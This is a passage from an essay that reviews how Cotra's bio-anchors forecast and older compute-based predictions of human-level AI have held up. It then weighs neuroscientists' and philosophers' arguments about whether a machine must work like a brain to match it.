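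His more damaging objection was to her assumption that better methods halve the necessary computing only every two to three years. At that rate, someone with twice the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-2 should be able to match GPT-2 using only techniques from before the transformer. With 8 to 16 times the computing behind AlphaGo, the methods of 2006 should produce a professional-level Go program. He found both hard to believe. If he was right, methods were improving much faster than she had assumed.

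### How the forecast has held up

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using calculations that John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch's data. The usual measure is "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training multiplied by how much more efficiently the latest methods use it. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

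The gap compounds over time. Over five years, the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected gives a factor of about 600, and the actual 10.7-fold growth gives about 140,000. Five years of actual growth therefore equalled more than nine years of the growth Cotra expected.

Cotra's 2020 forecast was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve at a broad task than at a narrow test. Later research suggested that matching an old result is the wrong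 thing to measure, since most of the easy gains are already gone. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the rate of progress was therefore justified, and his expectation that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median looks better than her forecast. But he had also expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander finds that this has not happened. The closest development was the arrival around 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer, but these are still transformers, and developers still improve them by spending more on computing. Systems descended from the GPT design have also far surpassed GPT-3.

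Crox ran an updated version of Cotra's model with Epoch's growth rates and got a date of about 2030. A rough calculation shows where such a date comes from. If methods became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, already ten times Cotra's lifetime anchor. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor late in 2030.

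Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one number was bad. That conclusion is premature, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The corrected model matches what many people currently expect, but it can't yet be checked against the actual date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, recalls that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed its inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Since two careful people can get 2030 and 2052 from the same spreadsheet, the forecast depends mostly on the inputs.

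The 2030 date also depends on the growth continuing. By then the largest training run would need about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP of actual computing. Some 120 million H100 chips running at 40% of full speed would take 100 days to do this. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the run would still be hundreds of times larger than Grok 4's.

### Older forecasts

Those who forecast only hardware did well. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and it did so in 2005. He expected 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and the fastest machine passed that speed in 2018.

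Moravec revised his forecast dates several times before settling on them. In the 1970s, by his own account, he thought that matching the brain would take 10¹² operations per second and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve this in ten years. No such programme appeared, and by the late 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years. In the 1980s he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 machine with that much power by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10¹⁴ and expected a $1,000 machine.

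That last forecast was about right. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that cost $1,599 in 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and more than 10¹⁴ in 16-bit. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec thought matching a brain would take about 4,000 times as much. In 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to do 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023. The RTX 4090 does at most a sixtieth of that.

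The forecasts of ability are harder to score, because most of their dates are still ahead.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | Cheap hardware for human-level machines in the 2020s | Speed reached, memory not; no machine with all human abilities |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open; less far-fetched than it looked in 2005 |
| Allen and Greaves (2011) | Singularity probably not this century | Open; progress came without the understanding they thought necessary |
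| Dettmers (2015) | Singularity unlikely this century | Open; one machine already has a tenth of the power he thought the brain had |
| Cotra (2020) | Transformative AI by 2052, with a 50% chance | Open; effective compute has grown much faster than she assumed |

Yudkowsky, too, brings up a forecast of his own. In 1999, as a teenager, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that improves itself beyond human level. He also cites Charles Platt's joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report fitted it with a median of about 2050. The joke is a weaker argument than it sounds, because if human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, people who said "a few decades" in the 1990s will have been roughly right.

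### Was processing power a useful guide?

These events support two opposite conclusions. One is that processing power was not enough. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1980s estimate for the brain, in the early 2000s, and the fastest reached 10¹⁵ by 2008. Nothing like human-level AI followed, because nobody had the software and the people running those machines were mostly simulating physics. Training runs later passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the resulting models still fell short of human ability in important ways.

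The other conclusion is that processing power was a good guide to ability, because ability rose steeply once training used about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. For sixty years before that, machines with far less power had done only narrow jobs. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, which is about as much as METR's tasks can reliably measure.

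The first conclusion is right about the assumption as stated. Having the brain's processing power does not by itself put a machine at or near human-level AI, and what happened in 2008 is enough to prove it. Moravec and Kurzweil would have agreed, since both said that the software had to follow.

The second has some merit, but the timing is less striking than it looks. On Carlsmith's range, the computing used in training passed that of a human lifetime sometime between about 2017 and 2025. With a window that wide, almost any burst of progress in recent AI would seem to confirm the comparison. If the brain's total marked a real threshold, progress should also change pace there. Alexander finds two changes of pace in the record, but neither coincides with 10²⁴ FLOP. The amount of computing in the largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and METR's task lengths began to grow faster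 around 2024, with the reasoning models.

Funding, data and the number of researchers grew along with computing power, so nobody can say exactly how much of the progress was due to computing power.

Still, someone in 1998 might have asked whether machines would rival people at a wide range of mental work in 2005, 2030 or 2200. McCarthy's view suggested that it could happen at any time, after the right breakthrough, and Allen and Greaves would later suggest the next century. The brain comparison pointed to the decades after 2020 and was the most useful of the three. Its estimate was good to within a few decades, which is helpful but too imprecise to show whether human-level AI was more likely in 2025 or in 2045.

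### What forecasters expect now

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who think today's methods will stop working.

That describes people who follow the subject closely, and many of them know one another. Researchers in general have given later dates. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question in 2022, so expert opinion on this has not been very stable. The question also sets a higher bar than human-level AI, since a machine could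 match people without beating them at everything.

Newer forecasting models mostly don't use comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. It still uses effective compute, but it estimates the amount required from METR's task lengths rather than from neurons or synapses. In August 2026 it reported that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier.

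This is a better way to forecast, because task lengths measure what machines can do. The weak point is now the step from METR's tasks to a whole job. A model could finish half of the 16-hour programming tasks it is given and still not replace any of a company's programmers, if they spend much of their week finding out what the customers want.

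## Whether a machine must work like a brain to match it

Forecasts based on METR's task lengths don't need an estimate of the brain's operations per second. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think nobody should have used such estimates, because they deny that a brain is a kind of computer. If they are right, the estimates may not measure anything real.

Some of these critics' claims are about how scientists should study brains, and others are about whether a machine could be conscious. Human-level AI depends only on what a machine can do, so a critic could be right about neuroscience or consciousness without affecting the forecasts.

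### Who could program a brain?

In *Brains as Computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette defines a computer as a programmable machine, whether electronic, analogue or quantum. By this definition, the brain would have to be programmable to count as even an unusual sort of computer. A machine is programmable if someone can change parts of it arbitrarily to make it do what they want. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Brette asks who could change the weights of a brain's synapses in this way.

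Brette rejects the idea that evolution programs the brain. The genome specifies proteins and limits how a brain can develop, but it contains no list of synaptic weights, or even a map of the brain's areas. Programming also means writing instructions to achieve a goal, while natural selection keeps or discards random changes, so Brette says that treating evolution as a programmer is intelligent design, not Darwinism. He also denies that a brain programs itself by learning, because learning changes synapses through particular biological processes that can't produce just any result. A cat, for example, can't "self-program" to play chess.

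Brette also discusses McCulloch and Pitts's proof that a network of on-off neurons can carry out any logical function if its weights have the right values. In their model, the modeller sets the weights, which stay fixed while the network runs, so only the neurons' activity changes. In a brain, the synapses also change as it works. Brette adds that a pile of transistors isn't a computer just because it could compute anything if someone wired it suitably.

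In *The brain, in theory*, a summary of his own book, Brette concludes that engineering concepts such as computation and information are poorly suited to the study of biological cognition. His argument is mainly about neuroscience, and he makes no claim in the summary about what machines can do.

Brette's point about parameters describes a difference that could affect ability, since a language model's weights are fixed after training, which makes it hard for the model to learn a job. But during training the weights change according to a fixed rule, much as Brette says synapses do, and nobody chooses them one by one. Developers can still copy or overwrite them, so the model remains programmable by his definition, even though it acquired its skills by learning.

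In 2019, Brette criticized the idea that neurons "encode" information. According to Wang (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机* ("Is the Brain a Computer?"), a group of DeepMind researchers replied that the success of AlphaGo, their Go program, owed nothing to theories of neural coding. Its developers didn't need to know whether "encoding" was a good metaphor for what neurons do.

### Two meanings of "computer"

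Timothy Lillicrap, one of those researchers, and Blake Richards argued in 2022 that the whole dispute is about the meaning of the word "computer". As Wang summarises their paper, computer scientists call any physical device a computer if it could in principle compute everything that is computable. In everyday use, a computer is a manufactured machine that processes its input step by step. Brains are computers by the computer scientists' definition but not by the everyday one.

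A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, given enough time and paper. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations this way. This is a difficulty for Brette's claim that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer. Someone can give a clerk instructions for long division and later replace them with different ones, which looks a lot like programming. Brette could reply that the instructions don't set the clerk's synapses to chosen values, but then the disagreement is about what "programmable" means.

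Neither definition of "computer" helps forecast when AI will reach human level. An old desktop with enough storage is a computer in the scientists' sense but is nowhere near human ability. And even if the brain isn't a computer in the everyday sense, a computer might still do everything people use their brains for. Marcus and Epstein disagreed about whether the brain is a computer, but they could still have made the same forecasts.

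### A simplification mistaken for the brain

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts that the computer model of the brain is useful but complains that scientists forget how much it leaves out. In her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*, she compares it with a theory, dominant around 1900, that explained everything the brain does as a chain of reflexes like the knee jerk. Critics at the time said this theory greatly underestimated the brain's complexity. Computational models replaced it in the mid-twentieth century, but scientists using them simplified the brain in another way, by studying what it has in common with computing machines and setting aside the rest of the biology.

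Researchers leave features of the brain out of an artificial network to make the model manageable, before they know whether those features matter. If the network then learns to name the objects in photographs, they may conclude that it explains how people recognise objects, and that the missing features must be irrelevant. Chirimuuta, in *The Details Might Just Matter*, calls this mistake the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a term from the philosopher A. N. Whitehead.

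Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, replies that a system can literally compute even when the description of its computation is simplified. A pocket calculator adds, although it can only handle numbers up to a certain length. Programmers describe a computer by the code they wrote, although the machine runs a version that another program has reordered and rewritten almost beyond recognition. Chirimuuta answers that people built these devices to fit the descriptions, whereas nobody built the brain to fit one. She compares a model of the brain to a weather simulation, which can predict a storm without being one. Sprevak suggests that natural selection could have fitted the brain to a description by favouring animals whose brains solved the problems of survival.

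Their exchange is about what neuroscientists can infer from their models. Chirimuuta also concludes that such models can't explain consciousness, because they cover only what brains share with computers. But she concedes that artificial systems have adequately duplicated human capacities such as speech recognition and language production.

The weather comparison is also a much weaker objection to machine ability, because when the result of a task is information, a good enough simulation does the task. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a program that simulates a chess player makes real chess moves, and one that simulates a tax adviser can give correct advice.

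### The cost of copying a brain

Chirimuuta also makes an argument about machines' abilities in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). She considers what silicon could do with a realistic amount of resources, rather than what it could do in principle. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if a formal description accounts for its behaviour and can feasibly run on a very different material. She argues that the brain's cognition doesn't meet this condition.

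Her reason is efficiency. A digital circuit uses only a few of its physical properties, such as whether a voltage is high or low, and it takes resources to keep the others from interfering. *The case against medium independence* (2024) gives the example of fans that stop computers from overheating. A system that uses more of its material's properties wastes less. The brain takes about 20% of the energy a resting body uses, so there was evolutionary pressure towards the more efficient design. A computer that copies the brain then needs a lot of resources to simulate what the brain's material does by itself.

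Chirimuuta's main example is chemistry. The effect of the chemicals released at a synapse depends on the shapes of particular proteins, but brain-inspired chips copy only the electrical signals. She concludes that human-like general AI won't happen without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of non-living hardware.

If she is right, Carlsmith's estimates are much too low, because they assume that a program can reproduce the useful part of the brain's work with a modest number of operations per spike. But her argument is about reproducing the brain's own processes in another material, and a machine can sometimes do the same task in a different way, as Byrnes's one-line program for a rhythm does. Evolution was also limited to what living cells can build. Cells can't make transistors that switch a billion times a second, so the brain's efficiency doesn't show that silicon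 has no efficient methods of its own.

The gap also looks smaller when energy use is measured per task. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and a computing cluster's 2 megawatts, which is about 120,000 times as much. But a cluster of that size can serve thousands of people at once. By the earlier estimate, a chip serving 20 users needs less energy per word than a person's brain does.

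That calculation covers only text, so controlling a robot or learning a job could still be far more expensive. GPT-6 Astra also cost far more per ARC-AGI-3 game than the human testers did. Chirimuuta's case would be stronger if such costs stayed high after several more years of engineering. She acknowledges that a technological breakthrough could change what is feasible.

### When the process is the algorithm

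Chatham listed the brain's lack of a split between hardware and software as one of his ten differences. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have built a theory around it called biological computationalism. In their summary, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they say that brains compute, but differently from digital computers in three respects.

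Brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and each affects the other. They also have no boundary between algorithm and hardware, so a change to an ion channel changes the computation. Their limited energy supply affects what they can represent and how they learn. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", meaning that the physical process is the computation and nobody could extract the program and run it on something else.

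Their paper, whose title SciTechDaily gives as "On biological and artificial consciousness", is about consciousness. They doubt that larger digital systems will be enough to make a machine conscious, but they say explicitly that such systems can become more capable. They don't insist on living tissue, since another material might be able to compute in the same style. *Can artificial systems become conscious* argues, against biological arguments in general, that a physical difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs biology, because a simulated process might serve the same function.

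Milinkovic and Aru write "consciousness (or mind-like cognition)", which could be read as including ability, but in their summary they don't name any task that a digital machine would fail. There is also some evidence that abilities don't depend on every physical detail. Caffeine blocks receptors on neurons throughout the brain, yet people can still do arithmetic after drinking coffee. Shiu's model of the fly brain also made good predictions with very simple neurons. Neither example rules out that some human ability depends on finer detail, but someone would have to identify that ability and show that it does.

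### Transformers are unlike brains

The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, whose essay in The Transmitter criticised transformers for lacking a sense of time, thinks AI will keep succeeding while it moves further away from neuroscience. His essay lists what AI has borrowed from brains, including the basic idea of storing information in the weights of connections. Image-recognition networks use a layered arrangement copied from the visual cortex. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, resembles the failure of synapses to pass on every spike.

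Transformers are based much less on biology. Most operations in a neural network multiply activations by stored weights, but attention multiplies activations by other activations, which Buonomano calls awkward to do with neurons. Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, aren't much closer to real neural circuits, because a digital computer lets engineers use whatever mathematics works.

Transformers are good evidence that a machine can do many cognitive tasks without working like a brain, but they can't show that this is true of every task, because today's models still fall short of people in some ways. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022) that genes direct a growth process that gives a brain vast amounts of information before it learns anything, while artificial networks start with very little. He doubts that anything close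 to human-like intelligence is possible without such a process. Language models have improved a lot since 2022 without one, but Hiesinger could still point to whatever they can't do as support for his view.

A claim like this is hard to test unless its proponents state in advance which ability needs which feature. Srikanth Ramaswamy was more specific when he told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and that biological detail would help greatly. Astra, which has a conventional design, has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Ramaswamy might not call that humanlike reasoning, but people need to reason to do such tasks. His team's results suggest a more modest role for biology. In preliminary work, artificial neurons that fired at different rates learned better than identical ones, and engineers can add that feature in software.

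Buonomano doesn't extend his optimism to consciousness. He imagines slowing the clock of a supposedly conscious program to one cycle per year and asks whether it would have the same feeling all year. The program would still give the same answers, only much later, so the puzzle has no bearing on which tasks it could do.

### Aircraft and birds

People who think AI can ignore the brain often point out that aeroplanes fly without looking much like birds, as Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model for designing artificial intelligence* (2020) does. The AI researcher Yann LeCun takes a middle position in Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017), recommending taking inspiration from biology without copying it, because retracing evolution would be very difficult engineering. Similarly, the Wright brothers noticed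 that birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance and built wings that could twist, but they used a propeller instead of flapping.

The comparison between AI and aeroplanes is weaker than it looks, because aeroplanes can't do everything birds can. They carry heavier loads and fly faster, but an airliner can't land on a branch or catch an insect. Airliners are useful without these abilities, but human-level AI must be able to do all the cognitive tasks that people can do. The equivalent in aviation would be one machine that could do everything a bird does in the air, and nobody has built that yet.

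Aircraft designers could also measure lift, as the Wrights did by testing model wings of different shapes in a wind tunnel. AI has no comparable theory. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, researchers want a set of principles that would hold for both brains and machines, but have "a muddle of details" instead. Without those principles, it is hard to tell which features of the brain a machine needs, as an aeroplane needs wings, and which it can do without, like feathers.

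Early aviation also offers a parallel to the processing-power assumption. In 1894, the inventor Hiram Maxim tested a huge flying machine with steam engines of more than 300 horsepower. It lifted off its track but had no adequate means of control, and it soon crashed. The Wrights flew in 1903 with about 12 horsepower because they had learned how to steer. Power still mattered, since flight required a light enough engine, but a comparison based on horsepower would have wrongly favored Maxim's machine.

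### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

Networks built from very different parts might still process information as brains do. Quanta Magazine reports that the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko's team found similarities in how artificial networks and people process sentences. In a 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf, Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of human brain activity. The recordings came from people who read or listened to text in a brain scanner and from others who read sentences with electrodes on the surface of their brains.

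The researchers gave each model the same text. They then used part of the data to fit a formula that predicted the brain's responses from the model's internal activity, and tested the formula on the rest. For sentences, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

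In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings and found a serious flaw in how the 2021 study had divided its data. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The study had chosen its test sentences at random, so the formula had often been fitted to the sentences on either side. With the data divided this way, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

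Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together when they divided the data. In the recordings they studied most closely, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the trained models could predict. The models' representations of context and sentence structure added only a little. This suggests that the models and the brain both track the words, as one would expect, but it is much weaker evidence that they process language in the same way. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that comparing the two is like "the myopic leading the myopic", because both are so poorly understood.

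Even a very close match to brain activity would be weak evidence of human-level ability. The best overall results in the 2021 study came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose longer texts tended to wander off the subject. If similarity to brain activity measured closeness to human ability, GPT-2 would have been nearly as capable as a person.

### What this means for critics and forecasters

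Critics who list differences between brains and machines usually assume that a machine must work like a brain to match it. The success of transformers makes this hard to accept as a general rule. Fixed weights may still be an obstacle, but nobody has made a comparable case that machines are limited by having a clock, which the brain lacks.

If machines can reach the same results as the brain by different methods, forecasters can't work out how many operations a machine will need from the number the brain uses. A machine may need far fewer for some tasks, as language models do for writing, and far more for others. Matching the brain's operation count therefore doesn't show that a machine is close to human ability.

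Carlsmith's estimate of sufficient computing power avoids this problem only if someone can write or train a program that does the brain's useful work with that much computing power. Chirimuuta's argument about cost challenges this condition. One test would be whether better training on ordinary chips can produce, at a reasonable price, an ability that machines lack, such as learning a job over several months.
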